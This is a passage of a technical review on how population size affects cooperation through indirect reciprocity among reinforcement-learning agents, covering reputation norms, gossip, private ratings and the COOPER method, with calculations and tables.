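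Learning must therefore have built most of the lead. It is unclear how it did so under stern judging, because that norm treats the two readings symmetrically. Giving everybody a good reputation at the start would break the symmetry, and small early differences might also grow, but Chiva Gil does not describe either. A lead that arises by chance at the start is not enough, because it has to last until the agents have learned to act on it. If their Q-tables started out random, Anastassacos and colleagues' ten learners should often have begun with a large enough lead, but they still ended up defecting.

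If the illustration is roughly right, Chiva Gil's algorithm should give less consistent results with ten agents than with 500. The ten agents might still cooperate in most runs, but cooperation would fail by chance more often. An average cooperation rate would not show this difference, since 80% can mean that agents cooperate fairly well in every run or that cooperation collapses in one run in five. Researchers who test the effect of population size should therefore report how many runs end in cooperation.

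### Fifty learners in two groups

An earlier experiment had found cooperation in a population larger than ten. Smit and Santos simulated 50 Q-learners, 45 in a majority group and 5 in a minority, to study whether the groups would treat each other fairly. Agents played the one-sided game. Each agent saw its partner's reputation and whether the partner belonged to its own group, but not its own reputation. The learning and exploration rates were both 0.1. Smit and Santos ran the simulation 50 times, for 250,000 interactions each time.

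Smit and Santos's agents cannot see their own reputation, but they avoid the failure predicted by the argument above because they credit whatever they receive to their own most recent action as a donor, and the update has no term for the next situation. *Learning Fair Cooperation in Systems of Indirect Reciprocity* (Smit and Santos, 2023), which presents an earlier version of the model, explains that this works because each new action overwrites the agent's old reputation, so the latest action is normally the one that earned the reward.

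An agent is equally likely to be donor or recipient, so about half the updates to an entry record a cost and half record what the agent received. Among discriminators, the entry for helping a good partner settles around (b − c)/2 and the entry for refusing one around zero. If only some partners respond to reputation, helping still has the higher value as long as bL > c, the same condition as before. The update has no discount factor, so the longer wait between encounters in a larger population does not weaken the incentive to help.

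The disadvantage is noise. According to the earlier paper, an agent may be a donor several times in a row and conclude that helping only lowers its payoff. This matters less when the benefit is larger. At b/c = 2, the entry for helping is about 0.5, and four donations in a row with nothing received between them push it below zero. The chance that an agent's next four roles are all donor roles is 1 in 16. At b/c = 10, the entry is about 4.5, and pushing it below zero would take 17 donations in a row, which is very unlikely.

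The results fit this pattern. Smit and Santos analysed all 65,536 combinations of a norm and a strategy for each group, assuming infinitely large groups. They then tested the 50 learners under norms that could sustain fair and cooperative equilibria, at b/c = 10. Under stern judging, learners came close to the predicted levels of cooperation and fairness. Under several other norms, they often did not reach the predicted equilibrium and ended with less cooperation, less fairness or both. For example, when stern judging applied within groups and simple standing between them, runs ended in each of three outcomes about equally often.

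The 50 learners also had to settle on a way to read the labels. *Fairness and Cooperation between Independent Reinforcement Learners through Indirect Reciprocity* (Smit and Santos, 2024), a short account of the same experiment, reports that the learners' starting estimates were random. Under stern judging, some runs ended with discriminators and others with paradoxical discriminators, and the learners cooperated well in both.

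At lower benefits, cooperation under stern judging became less likely and depended heavily on the starting estimates. Smit and Santos tested this dependence by giving some agents initial tables that favoured discriminating, whatever the partner's group. Unlike the seeds among the ten learners, these agents keep learning and can switch to defection, so they cannot permanently remove the defecting equilibrium. They still give the population a helpful head start, which is further evidence of a tipping point.

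Cooperation in a small group can also depend on a larger one. In the stability analysis at b/c = 5, the minority could not sustain cooperation even among its own members if the majority always defected, but the majority could cooperate while the minority defected. Members of a 10% minority meet one another in only one encounter in ten. If nobody else responds to reputation, a good label is worth 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 to them, half the cost of earning it. The minority's small size matters only because it reduces the share of encounters that are internal, so a separate population of five agents, which would have only internal encounters, would not have this problem.

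### Why these studies cannot isolate population size

Taken together, the experiments seem to show that cooperation improves as populations grow:

| Population size (N) | Norm | Game | Learning rate | Exploration | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Stern judging | Two-sided | 0.01 | 10% | Defection at b/c = 5, about 40% cooperation at b/c = 10 |
| 50, in two groups | Stern judging | One-sided | 0.1 | 10% | Close to the predicted cooperation at b/c = 10, less reliable at lower ratios |
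| 100 | Image scoring, with forced refusal of bad partners | Two-sided | 0.1 | Falls from 100% to 1% | Discriminators at b/c = 5 |
| 500 | Stern judging | Two-sided | Not stated | Not stated | Cooperation |

The learning rate rises tenfold between the first row and the second, and the game, the update and the observed state also change. Any of these changes could explain the improvement, so the trend is not evidence that size helps. Larger populations could even make cooperation harder, and a better algorithm may have compensated for that, so the studies are equally weak evidence that size makes no difference.

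The amount of experience also varies. The ten learners each played about 400,000 times over 10,000 episodes. The 50 learners had only about 10,000 encounters each, half as donor and half as recipient, and still learned to cooperate at b/c = 10. The ten therefore probably did not fail for lack of experience, although their lower learning rate offsets part of the advantage of playing more.

The 500-agent result shows that independent Q-learners can find cooperation in a large population. It does not show how likely they are to do so, or how that likelihood changes between 10 and 500 agents. An experiment to measure that change would have to vary only the population size and keep the algorithm, the observed state, the payoffs and the number of encounters per agent the same.

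## Norms learned from scratch by 10, 30 and 60 agents

A central party rated the 500 Q-learners that cooperated under stern judging, so they did not have to invent a norm. When ten Q-learners also had to learn how to rate one another, they defected unless they had seeds or extra rewards. COOPER ("COOPeration with Emergent Reputation") is a 2026 learning method for this harder task. Its agents learn both how to rate others and how to act on ratings, using only the game's payoffs.

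In tests of COOPER with 10, 30 and 60 agents, the cooperation rate fell from 73% to 34%. The algorithm and the payoffs stayed the same, which makes this the most direct test so far of the effect of population size on learning agents. Other things did change with the number of agents, including how often they trained and how long they waited to meet the same partner again.

### How COOPER agents rate and act

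Each agent has a private rating of every other agent, from −1 to 1, and all ratings start each episode at 0. A fixed social network determines who gossips with whom, but an agent can play with anyone. At every step all the agents pair up at random, and each goes through the same sequence:

1. The agent receives its neighbours' ratings. A neural network called the gossip module combines them with the agent's own ratings.
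2. A second network, the policy, decides whether to help the partner. It takes into account the agent's updated rating of the partner and the neighbours' ratings of the agent itself.
3. Both players act and receive their payoffs.
4. A third network, the interaction module, revises the agent's rating of its partner. Its inputs are the current rating and what both players did in their last two games with each other.

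At the end of the episode, each agent trains on its stored steps using PPO, a standard algorithm that makes actions more likely if they led to higher payoffs than expected, but limits how much the policy can change in one update. The discount factor is 0.99 per step.

Ratings have no fixed meaning at the start. Agents can end up with different scales, so that one treats a rating of 0.7 as favourable and another does not. They do see how their neighbours rate them, and a learner needs this information to connect its defection with the later losses.

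The interaction module also makes direct reciprocity possible without gossip. An agent can lower its rating of a partner that refused to help it and refuse that partner next time, much like tit-for-tat. To test each module's contribution, COOPER's developers removed them one at a time in a group of ten agents. Cooperation did not emerge when they removed the interaction module, and it fell substantially but did not disappear when they removed the gossip module.

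A test that placed one learning COOPER agent among nine fixed agents shows how gossip can help. The fixed agents help only partners they rate above 0.5. They add 0.25 to a partner's rating when it helps them and subtract 0.25 when it refuses, so a newcomer with a rating of 0 has to help the same agent three times before getting anything back. Each act of help lowers its payoff by 0.3, for a total loss of 0.9. Two agents meet only five or six times per episode, and the remaining two or three games, at 0.2 each, would return only about 0.5.

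Gossip spreads some of the credit for each act to the neighbours of the agent that received help, so the newcomer needs fewer acts per partner. The COOPER agent learned to cooperate, and when it occupied the hub of the network, the fixed agents also began to help one another.

### Results at three sizes

For the size test, all the agents were COOPER agents and learned at the same time. They gossiped over scale-free networks, in which a few hubs have many links and most agents have few. Each new agent joins such a network by linking to two existing ones, preferably those that already have many links. Helping cost 0.3 and gave the partner 0.5, and both players in a pair could help. Each population trained for 30,000 steps:

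| Population size (N) | Cooperation rate | Average path length | Steps per episode | Episodes | Meetings per pair per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 72.6% | 1.5–1.7 | 50 | 600 | 5.6 |
| 30 | 39.8% | 2.4–2.6 | 150 | 200 | 5.2 |
| 60 | 33.6% | 2.9–3.1 | 300 | 100 | 5.1 |

Path length is the number of links on the shortest route between two agents. COOPER's developers lengthened the episodes so that each pair would meet about five times at every population size. The last two columns follow from the episode lengths and random pairing.

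Each cooperation rate is an average over six runs with different random seeds. The spread between runs appears in COOPER's plots but is not stated beside these averages. With only six runs, one or two could shift the average considerably, so the average of about 40% at N = 30 could come from six similar runs or from a couple that cooperated well while the others collapsed.

COOPER agents cooperated more at every population size than PPO agents without the rating modules and agents using LR2, which scales an agent's reward by its reputation. The PPO agents received the same observations as the COOPER agents, but they still ended up defecting in a separate test with ten agents and a cost of only 0.1, so COOPER's rating modules help. With ten agents, COOPER also did better than two "opponent-shaping" methods, which try to influence how other agents learn.

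The benefit-to-cost ratio (b/c) was only 1.67, so an agent had to get back 60% of the benefit to justify helping, compared with 20% at the ratio of 5 usual in this literature. If everyone shared a public norm such as stern judging, helping would be worthwhile only when discriminators led paradoxical discriminators by more than 60 percentage points. Reaching 73% cooperation with ten agents is impressive at this ratio, since ten Q-learners nearly all defected at b/c = 5 even though they had a good norm.

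The decline is consistent with the success of the 500 Q-learners, because COOPER agents have to develop compatible private ratings at payoffs that leave little room for error.

The results for 30 and 60 agents are also below 50%. An untrained policy network usually chooses between two actions about equally often, so these groups probably finished with less cooperation than they started with. They probably moved towards defection early on, rather than improving slowly from a low starting point, and by the end either had not recovered or were still moving towards defection.

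### Does gossip travel too slowly?

COOPER's developers suspect that gossip becomes less efficient in larger networks. With ten agents, a change in one rating reaches nearly everyone within two steps, while sixty agents are about three links apart on average. The developers think this greater distance slows agreement on reputations and weakens the signal that agents need to sustain cooperation.

The delay alone is too short to explain the decline. Gossip moves one link per step, so a penalty takes three steps to arrive with sixty agents and 1.6 with ten. At a discount factor of 0.99 per step, the penalty has a weight of 0.97 with sixty agents and 0.98 with ten. Losing a benefit of 0.5 therefore reduces an agent's discounted return by about 0.485 instead of 0.492, still far more than the 0.3 it saves by refusing. The delay is also a smaller share of the episode with sixty agents (1%) than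 with ten (about 3%), because episodes grew faster than path lengths.

A weaker signal is a more plausible explanation. The average number of neighbours rises only slightly with group size, from 3.2 with ten agents to 3.7 with thirty and 3.9 with sixty. So when an agent defects, its victim's first round of gossip reaches about 36% of the other agents in a group of ten, but only 13% in a group of thirty and 7% in a group of sixty. The rest hear of it through intermediaries, who mix the news with their own ratings.

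Suppose each agent averages its own rating with those of four neighbours. A change of 1 in the victim's rating then changes a neighbour's rating by 0.2, and along a single path the change shrinks to 0.04 after two links and 0.008 after three. Other paths and later rounds add to this, and COOPER agents can learn better weights than a simple average. But even a modest weakening matters at b/c = 1.67, because an agent gains by refusing to help if refusing lowers its chance of receiving help by less than 60 percentage points.

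Such losses matter much less when benefits are higher. In a test with three agents and a benefit-to-cost ratio of 10, Lin and colleagues varied how many past ratings counted toward a reputation. Their learner earned 4.36 per interaction when only the latest rating counted and 4.26 when all past ratings did, so diluting the effect of each act reduced its payoff by only about 2%. At that ratio, a drop of just over 10 percentage points in the chance of receiving help is enough to deter defection.

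If slow gossip explains the decline in cooperation, then on a fully connected network, where every agent is one link from every other at any population size, cooperation should decline little as the population grows. This prediction remains untested because COOPER's developers report results on fully connected networks only for ten agents.

Their comparison of networks at N = 10 provides some evidence against it. Cooperation was highest on scale-free networks, lower on small-world networks, which combine tight local clusters with a few long-range links, and lowest on fully connected ones. If short paths mattered most, fully connected networks should have done best. COOPER's developers attribute the order to hubs, which can stabilize cooperation. The advantage of hubs may hide a smaller benefit of short paths. It is also another reason the outcome could change with size, since a hub in a larger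 network directly reaches a smaller share of the population.

In a later experiment with 15 learners, *Gossip Agents* (Wu and Silva, 2026) varied how far gossip could reach. The learners were deep Q-networks, which replace the Q-table with a neural network. They formed new random groups of five at every step and played a prisoner's dilemma with everyone in their group. They cooperated in about 95% of rounds whether gossip reached only nearby agents or the whole population, and in nearly none without reputations. Gossip that reached everyone slowed learning slightly and made the runs more variable.

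This result weakens the slow-gossip explanation only a little, because Wu and Silva's agents depended on gossip much less than COOPER's. Wu and Silva's agents followed fixed rating rules and received a bonus equal to their average reputation, between −1 and 1. Among cooperators, a habitual cooperator earned 2 plus a bonus of nearly 1, while a habitual defector earned 3 but lost nearly 1 for its bad reputation. Cooperation therefore earned more even if no agent acted on its partner's reputation.

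Wu and Silva point out that the agents also learned a lot first-hand. Each saw four others per step, so after ten steps it had seen about 97% of the population. A COOPER agent in a group of sixty has met about 16% of the others after ten steps. Gossip reach did matter in Wu and Silva's other environment, where ten agents gathered apples on a grid and could see only their surroundings. Sharing opinions more widely led those agents to preserve the apple supply for longer. Gossip may therefore become important when agents see little for themselves, as in COOPER's larger groups.

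### Have the larger groups finished learning?

COOPER's published training procedure updates the networks at the end of each episode, so longer episodes meant fewer updates. In 30,000 steps, the group of ten agents had about 600 rounds of training, the group of thirty had 200 and the group of sixty had 100. COOPER's developers do not discuss this difference, although they do say that they compare the groups over the same number of steps.

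Each agent played 30,000 games whatever the population size, because everyone played at every step. But the agents in the larger groups received that experience in bigger batches and had fewer chances to adjust their behaviour in response to one another.

Bigger batches can also keep learners defecting for longer, as they did in Geng and colleagues' stag hunt. Their formulas do not apply to COOPER, which uses a different algorithm, but the same effect is possible because COOPER's batches grow from 50 games per agent in the smallest group to 300 in the largest.

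A longer run would help show whether the 60 agents were still learning or had reached a worse stable outcome. They would need 180,000 steps to complete 600 episodes. If cooperation then rose to around 70%, the original result would mostly reflect the fixed number of steps. If it stayed near 34% or kept falling, more training would not solve the problem. A second test could show whether batch size matters by keeping the run at 30,000 steps but updating the networks every 50 steps in every group.

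Each agent also has a harder learning problem in a larger group. With 60 agents instead of 10, each agent has to maintain 59 ratings instead of 9, and the population has 3,540 private ratings instead of 90. The gossip module has to combine longer lists, while each game still gives the agent direct evidence about only one partner.

Lin and colleagues' tests with up to 30 agents suggest that a large number of opponents is not a serious obstacle in itself. Besides the pools with about half cooperators, they tested pools with other proportions, and the proportion mattered far more than the group size:

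| Intended share of cooperators among opponents | Learner's payoff, N = 5 | Learner's payoff, N = 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.93 | 0.80 |
| 80% | 3.36 | 3.59 |

Even the small differences between the two sizes probably come from rounding. With four opponents in the smaller group, the intended cooperator shares of 20% and 80% became 25% and 75%.

In those tests, however, the opponents followed fixed rules. When everyone learns, the share of cooperators is not set in advance, and if one agent fails to learn a useful response, cooperation becomes less rewarding for the rest. Lin and colleagues list a setting in which all the agents learn, but only for groups of three. COOPER's decline may therefore come from the difficulty of learning together, which cannot show up in a test with a single learner.

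### Waiting for the same partner

Some of the cooperation among COOPER agents may be direct reciprocity, because the interaction module remembers the last two games with the same partner. COOPER agents discount every step, so direct reciprocity among them weakens as the population grows. COOPER's developers do not consider this explanation, but they report their settings in enough detail to test it with a short calculation.

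Suppose agents ignore gossip and respond only to how a partner treated them last time. An agent that refuses to help saves c = 0.3 now and loses b = 0.5 when it next meets the same partner. That happens after N − 1 steps on average, so the agent weights the loss by the effective discount for a random wait. Defection is unprofitable only if this weight exceeds c/b = 0.6.

The end of the episode lowers the weight further, because ratings return to 0 before the next one begins. If an agent refuses a partner and does not meet it again in the same episode, it escapes the penalty. The last two columns allow for this by averaging over every step of an episode:

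| Population size (N) | Average wait for the same partner | Effective discount in an endless game | Effective discount with episodes | Average net gain from refusing once, with episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 steps | 0.92 | 0.76 | −0.08 |
| 30 | 29 steps | 0.77 | 0.66 | −0.03 |
| 60 | 59 steps | 0.63 | 0.55 | +0.03 |

In an endless game, direct reciprocity would be barely stable with sixty agents. With the episodes that COOPER's developers used, it would be stable with ten agents, weakly stable with thirty and unstable with sixty. The incentive to cooperate and the measured cooperation rate therefore both fall as the population grows, even though the number of meetings per pair hardly changes.

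The calculation assumes that a partner answers each refusal with one refusal. COOPER agents could learn to punish for longer, which would strengthen the incentive at every size. Gossip could also bring the penalty forward to the next game, whoever the partner is, so that its weight would be close to 0.99 at all three sizes. The waiting explanation therefore works only if gossip does not adequately replace personal experience. The two explanations are compatible, because a weaker gossip signal would make agents depend more on meeting the same partner again.

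Two experiments would test how much waiting matters. The first is to raise the discount factor to about 0.9985 for sixty agents, which gives them the same effective discount in an endless game as ten agents have at 0.99. Their episodes would also need to be longer, because agents never receive a penalty that would fall after the episode ends, whatever the discount factor. The second is to lower the cost to 0.1. This reduces the threshold to 0.2, far below the effective discount at all three sizes, so any decline caused by waiting should largely disappear. The COOPER experiments used this lower cost only with ten agents.

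Longer paths, fewer updates, more ratings and longer waits could each explain why cooperation falls as N grows from 10 to 60, and three average cooperation rates are too few to separate these explanations. Longer waits are unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the incentive in the table falls by similar amounts from 10 to 30 agents and from 30 to 60, whereas most of the measured decline in cooperation happened between 10 and 30.

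### Is the learned norm an equilibrium?

COOPER's developers say that the norm learned by ten agents on a fully connected network is a Nash equilibrium, in which no agent gains by deviating alone. The simplified version of the norm that they print does not support this. The comparison with larger groups would be easier to interpret if the ten agents had reached a stable equilibrium.

According to that version, an agent helps partners it rates above −0.3 and refuses those it rates below −0.6. Between these values, the probability of helping rises steadily with the rating. The agent lowers its rating of a partner by about 1 after helping them and raises it by about 1 after refusing.

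Suppose agent A follows this rule and starts with a rating of 0 for agent B. It helps B, lowers the rating to −1, refuses B at their next encounter, raises the rating to 0 and helps again. A's ratings depend only on what A itself did, so it alternates between helping and refusing whatever B does. B's payoffs over four encounters are as follows:

| Encounter | A's action | B follows the rule | B refuses once, then follows the rule | B always refuses |
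|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Helps | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | Refuses | 0 | −0.3 | 0 |
| 3 | Helps | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| 4 | Refuses | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.25 |

COOPER's developers check only the case in which B refuses once and then returns to the rule. B gains nothing from this if it values early and late payoffs equally, and gains slightly if it discounts later payoffs, because the 0.5 comes first. But if B always refuses, it earns 0.25 per encounter, two and a half times what it earns by following the rule, so the printed rule is not a Nash equilibrium.

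In the full policy, an agent's own reputation also matters: agents with better reputations are more likely to help a partner with any given rating. Under the printed updates, B raises its rating of A each time B refuses to help, which improves A's reputation and makes A more willing to help. If B's refusals made A less willing instead, they could protect the norm. B's influence on A's reputation is probably small, since B is only one of nine agents rating A.

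The trained networks may still respond to defection in ways that the simplified rule leaves out. The interaction module receives the partner's actions, so it could learn to punish refusals. A direct test would be to replace one trained COOPER agent with a permanent defector and compare the two agents' payoffs.

If A's rating of B records only what A did last, as in the simplified rule, it contains no information about whether B tends to help others. Spreading such ratings faster or more widely through gossip would not help anyone identify defectors. Shorter paths would then do little for cooperation, which is another reason to doubt that path length explains the decline.

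The size test used scale-free networks, where hub agents learned to behave much like those on the fully connected network. Agents with few links learned to always help a partner, except after an encounter in which both had helped, when they helped only some of the time. If those agents do respond this way, a permanent defector would always receive help from them and earn 0.5 per encounter, while two agents that help each other earn at most 0.2.

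By contrast, agents that follow the leading eight norms generally help partners who have just helped and refuse those who have not. The pattern among the COOPER agents with few links appears much easier to exploit. This suggests that the 73% cooperation among ten agents may be temporary, because the agents had not yet discovered how profitable defection was. In a longer run, cooperation might fall in the small group too, which could narrow the gap between 10 and 60 agents.

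### Initial ratings and dishonest gossip

COOPER's results depend strongly on the ratings that agents have at the start of an episode. With ten agents on a scale-free network, its developers found these cooperation rates:

| Initial ratings | Cooperation rate |
|---|---|
| All 0 (the setting in the size test) | 72.6% |
| All −1 | 56% |
| Random | 48% |
| All 1 | 38% |

Starting ratings at 1, the maximum, reduced cooperation by about as much as tripling the population did. Ratings that start at 0 can rise or fall, but those that start at 1 can only fall. COOPER's developers suggest that this deprives agents of the contrast they need to tell good partners from bad ones.

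They also take the better result for an initial rating of −1 as a sign that agents tend to rate cooperators higher. That may be true on scale-free networks, but it is the reverse of the simplified norm from the fully connected network, where an agent lowers its rating of a partner after helping it. Once agents have learned that norm, the initial ratings should hardly matter. An agent that starts with a rating of 1 would help twice in a row and then alternate, while one that starts at −1 would refuse first and then alternate. The large differences in the table therefore probably arise during learning, when the initial ratings influence which norm the agents find.

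This sensitivity makes the size test harder to interpret. Of the four starting values, 0 was best for ten agents, but it may not be best for thirty or sixty. The decline might be smaller or larger with a different starting value at each size.

Agents in the size test also gossiped honestly, which favours cooperation. When COOPER's developers let ten agents manipulate the ratings they shared, cooperation fell from 73% to 47%. The developers call this experiment preliminary and propose two defences. Agents could train against false ratings, or keep a trust score for each neighbour based on how well its past gossip matched what they later saw for themselves.

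Trust scores depend on checking, and agents have fewer chances to check in larger groups. Over ten steps, an agent meets about 69% of the others in a group of ten, 30% in a group of thirty and 16% in a group of sixty. Agents in larger groups therefore rely more on second-hand ratings and take longer to discover that a neighbour has misled them. Dishonest gossip could well do more damage in larger groups, but the COOPER experiments tested its effects only with ten agents.

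## Keeping opinions in agreement as the group grows

COOPER agents keep private ratings, and they cooperated less when gossip about those ratings was dishonest. Private ratings can undermine cooperation even when every agent is honest and follows the same norm, because observers who disagree about a partner also disagree about whether refusing to help that partner was justified. According to *We both think you did wrong* (2023), a single disagreement can cascade until all opinions are bad or essentially random.

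### One error among three agents

Suppose agents A, B and C play the one-sided game under stern judging, and each sees everything the others do. All three are in good standing until B helps C and A mistakes the help for a refusal. Two more encounters, without any further mistakes, can divide the group:

| Event | A considers bad | B considers bad | C considers bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| A misreads B's action | B | – | – |
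| A refuses to help B | B | A | A |
| C refuses to help A | B and C | A | A |

A believes it was right to refuse B, but B and C think A refused a good partner. When C then refuses A, B approves, but A considers itself good and rates C as bad. From then on, A refuses B and C, and they refuse A. Each refusal confirms what both sides already believe, so only another error can end the division.

The error would have disappeared if the encounters had come in a different order, with B as the next donor. B would then have helped a partner that A considered good, and A would have corrected its opinion of B.

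Under stern judging, two observers of the same act agree about the donor if they agree about the recipient, and disagree if they don't. Each donation therefore copies the pattern of disagreement about the recipient onto the donor. A pattern that contains the error is no more likely to be copied than one that doesn't, so the error spreads to the whole group with probability 1/N, which is a third for three agents, 10% for ten and 2% for fifty. If it does spread, A ends up at odds with everyone else, but the others go on helping one another, so the group loses only 2/N of its donations.

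A single error does less harm in a larger group in both respects, but it takes longer to disappear. By the same argument, an error that eventually disappears lasts about 19 encounters among ten agents and 175 among fifty. The larger group also has more observers who can make new errors in the meantime. If each bystander misreads one act in a thousand, the group of ten makes about 0.15 new errors while it recovers from the first, and the group of fifty makes about eight. The larger group will therefore rarely be in full agreement.

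### Private opinions among 50 agents

Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues (2018), in *Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information*, tested all of the leading eight with private ratings. Each bystander had a 90% chance of seeing an encounter and misread what it saw 5% of the time. Schmid (2021) reprints the study with its full results in *Evolution of cooperation via (in)direct reciprocity under imperfect information*.

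The first simulations used a population of 90 with fixed strategies, split equally among discriminators, unconditional helpers and defectors. Under stern judging, the discriminators gave good ratings to 50.0% of one another, 50.5% of the helpers and 49.5% of the defectors. An agent that always helped was therefore only one percentage point more likely to receive help from a discriminator than one that never helped. At b = 5, this difference is worth 0.05 per encounter, far less than the cost of helping, which is 1.

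Hilbe and colleagues then let 50 agents imitate one another at b/c = 5. In each simulation, the agents could choose between one of the leading eight strategies, unconditional help and unconditional defection. Three of the results were as follows:

| Norm | Time with discriminators | Time in universal defection |
|---|---|---|
| Stern judging | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Simple standing | 0.5% | 99.4% |
| Consistent standing | 89.1% | 10.6% |

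With public ratings, Santos and colleagues' equations give 82% cooperation for 50 agents under stern judging at the same b/c ratio. The error rates differ, but that difference can't explain a fall from 82% to almost zero.

Simple standing instead fails because defectors earn good ratings by refusing to help one another. Discriminators therefore considered them good about 31% of the time and often helped them.

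Consistent standing is a third-order norm that differs from stern judging only when a bad donor meets a bad partner. The donor then becomes good only by helping. Consistent standing was the most successful of the eight norms, but its cooperation rate rarely exceeded 65%. Only two of the others sustained any cooperation.

The evolutionary simulations all used 50 agents, so they do not show whether private ratings do more harm in larger groups. Hilbe and colleagues varied the population size, N, when they calculated how many encounters a population of discriminators needs to recover from a single disagreement. For four of the leading eight, this number grows roughly in proportion to N. For the other four, including stern judging, it grows as N log N, which fits the figures of 19 and 175 above.

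The copying argument suggests that stern judging eventually fails in small groups too. Errors keep occurring, and the norm does not favour agreement over disagreement, so ratings should become random even among ten agents. The average loss of agreement for each donation an agent makes is about the same at every size. A small group stays in agreement for long periods and occasionally splits suddenly, whereas a large one loses agreement more steadily.

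Schmid also tested two remedies. The first was generosity, which works well in direct reciprocity. Agents sometimes helped a partner they considered bad, or gave a good rating where the norm called for a bad one. Generous ratings made matters worse because each agent forgave at random, which created new disagreements. Generous actions helped slightly at best.

The second remedy was a graded score. Each agent adds to or subtracts from its score for a partner and considers the partner good if the score is above a threshold, so one misread act seldom changes whether the partner is considered good. This restored high cooperation under four of the leading eight norms, even with a lot of noise.

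### How gossip must grow with the population

Agents can also keep the simple labels and reach agreement by gossiping. In *A mechanistic model of gossip, reputations, and cooperation*, Kawakatsu, Kessinger and Plotkin (2023) calculate how much gossip is enough. After each period of private observation, agents gossip for k rounds. In each round, for each member of the population, every agent picks a random peer and adopts that peer's opinion of the member.

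Two agents are certain to agree once they have copied the same peer, which happens with probability 1/N in each round. The share of pairs who disagree about a given agent therefore falls by a factor of about

$$e^{-k/N}$$

After 20 rounds, the factor is 0.14 among ten agents and 0.67 among fifty. The larger group would need 100 rounds to reach 0.14. The number of rounds needed to reach the same factor therefore grows in proportion to the population. The number of consultations about each agent grows with the square of the population, from 200 among ten agents to 5,000 among fifty.

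Pires and colleagues use the same formula in their 2026 model but describe a round as one random agent adopting another's opinions. Under that description, the formula would greatly overstate the effect of gossip, because it holds only if everyone takes part in every round.

Agents don't need complete agreement. Write τ for k/N, β for b/c, u for the rate at which observers assign the wrong rating and e for the rate at which intended help fails. Kawakatsu and colleagues show that discriminators under stern judging are stable against unconditional helpers and defectors if and only if β is above β\* and τ is above τ\*, where

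$$\beta^*=\frac{1}{(1-2u)(1-e)}, \qquad \tau^*=\ln\left[\left(2-\frac{\beta}{\beta-\frac{1}{2(1-u)}}\right)\frac{\beta}{\beta-\beta^*}\right]$$

The first condition is the one that applies to public ratings. The second sets the minimum amount of gossip. *Indirect reciprocity under opinion synchronization* (2024) derives the same minimum from a different framework.

At b/c = 5, with both error rates at 2%, τ\* is about 0.12. Solving the equations for 20 rounds of gossip gives these results:

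| Population size (N) | Disagreement left after 20 rounds | Cooperation among discriminators | Rounds needed for stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 14% | 93% | 2 |
| 50 | 67% | 69% | 6 |
| 100 | 82% | 59% | 12 |
| 500 | 96% | 51% (unstable) | 60 |

The equations treat the population as large in everything except gossip, so the figures for ten agents are approximate. With a fixed amount of gossip, discriminators cooperate less as the group grows. They also stop being stable above about 170 agents, or above about 60 when b/c = 2.

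Kawakatsu and colleagues also simulated 100 imitators with τ = 0.4 (40 rounds). Populations that started with enough discriminators tended towards cooperation, but universal defection remained stable. Without gossip, all six populations in the comparison ended in defection.

Larger groups need more rounds of gossip because each of these agents replaces its opinion with that of one random peer, who may well hold the minority view. If each agent instead asked three peers and adopted the majority opinion, the number of rounds would hardly depend on N. In a large population where 70% considered somebody good, that share would rise to 78% after one round and above 99% after four. Agents that combine several opinions, as COOPER agents do, may therefore need much less gossip than the formula implies.

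A common source also removes the dependence on size. In a second version of the model, one randomly chosen agent serves as the source in each gossip period, and every other agent adopts its opinion of a given agent with probability Q. This has the same effect as peer-to-peer gossip with

$$\tau=-\ln(1-Q^2)$$

N does not appear in this formula. At b/c = 5 and the same error rates, discriminators are stable if each agent consults the source about a third of the time, whether the population has 50 members or 500. The source makes as many mistakes as anyone else, but it helps because agents who consult it share its mistakes.

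### A central learner that chooses the norm

A central authority could choose the norm as well as spread the ratings. Pires and colleagues had a learning agent do this for the 100 discriminators, unconditional helpers and defectors it oversaw.

At each step, the learner receives only the shares of L sampled encounters in which a donor helped a good partner, refused a good partner, helped a bad partner or refused a bad partner. It then picks one of the 16 second-order norms. Reputations settle under that norm, and one imitator may copy another or switch strategy at random. The learner's reward is the resulting cooperation rate.

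The learner never sees the imitators' strategies, although the best choice of norm may depend on them. With three strategies, the number of possible mixes is

$$\frac{(N+2)(N+1)}{2}$$

This is 66 for ten agents, 1,326 for fifty and 5,151 for the hundred in the experiment. For 500 agents it would be 125,751.

The task is easier than these numbers make it look, because most of the additional mixes are nearly identical. The same norm usually suits a population with 50 discriminators in 100 and one with 51. The learner mainly needs to estimate the share of each strategy, and the precision of that estimate depends on the number of observations rather than the size of the population. An estimated cooperation rate near 50% has a standard error of 5 percentage points with 100 observations and 1.6 points with 1,000.

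Slower change is probably a greater difficulty. At most one imitator changes strategy per step, so raising the share of discriminators by 30 percentage points takes at least 3 steps among ten agents, 30 among a hundred and 150 among 500. The learner therefore has to wait longer in a larger population to find out whether a norm works. Each test run lasted 2,000 steps, which gave each of the 100 imitators about 20 chances to change but would have given each of 500 only about four.

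Pires and colleagues first calculated how well a sample of observations identifies the mix of strategies. They measured uncertainty as entropy, which is high when many mixes fit the observations about equally well. On average, entropy fell as L increased, but it varied more between mixes, because some remained hard to identify even from large samples.

How the model generates observations may have made this harder than necessary. A discriminator should stand out because it treats good and bad partners differently. The published formulas instead multiply the overall cooperation rate by the share of partners in good or bad standing, as if donors ignored reputation. If 90% of a population of discriminators were good, the learner would see help for a bad partner in about 9% of encounters, although discriminators almost never give such help.

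The learner trained for 2 million steps with PPO, the algorithm that COOPER uses, and with L, the number of observations, set to 1, 10, 100 or 1,000. Cooperation generally rose with L, though not at every step. With one observation, the learner did about as well as a random choice of norms, and it applied the same norm across a broad range of populations. With 1,000 observations, it adapted its choice more closely to the population's mix and more often picked norms known to support cooperation.

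Even with many observations, the learner did worse than stern judging or image scoring applied permanently. It could have matched a fixed norm without any observations by making the same choice every time, so its shortfall reflects a failure to learn a good policy as well as a lack of information. Pires and colleagues report that learners often spent long periods near universal defection and lost what they had learned about other conditions. Training on several populations at once, with different starting mixes, improved the results.

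The experiment used a fixed population of 100 agents, who all shared the same ratings because gossip was assumed to be unlimited. It therefore does not test whether a central learner can handle private opinions.

### Language models as judges

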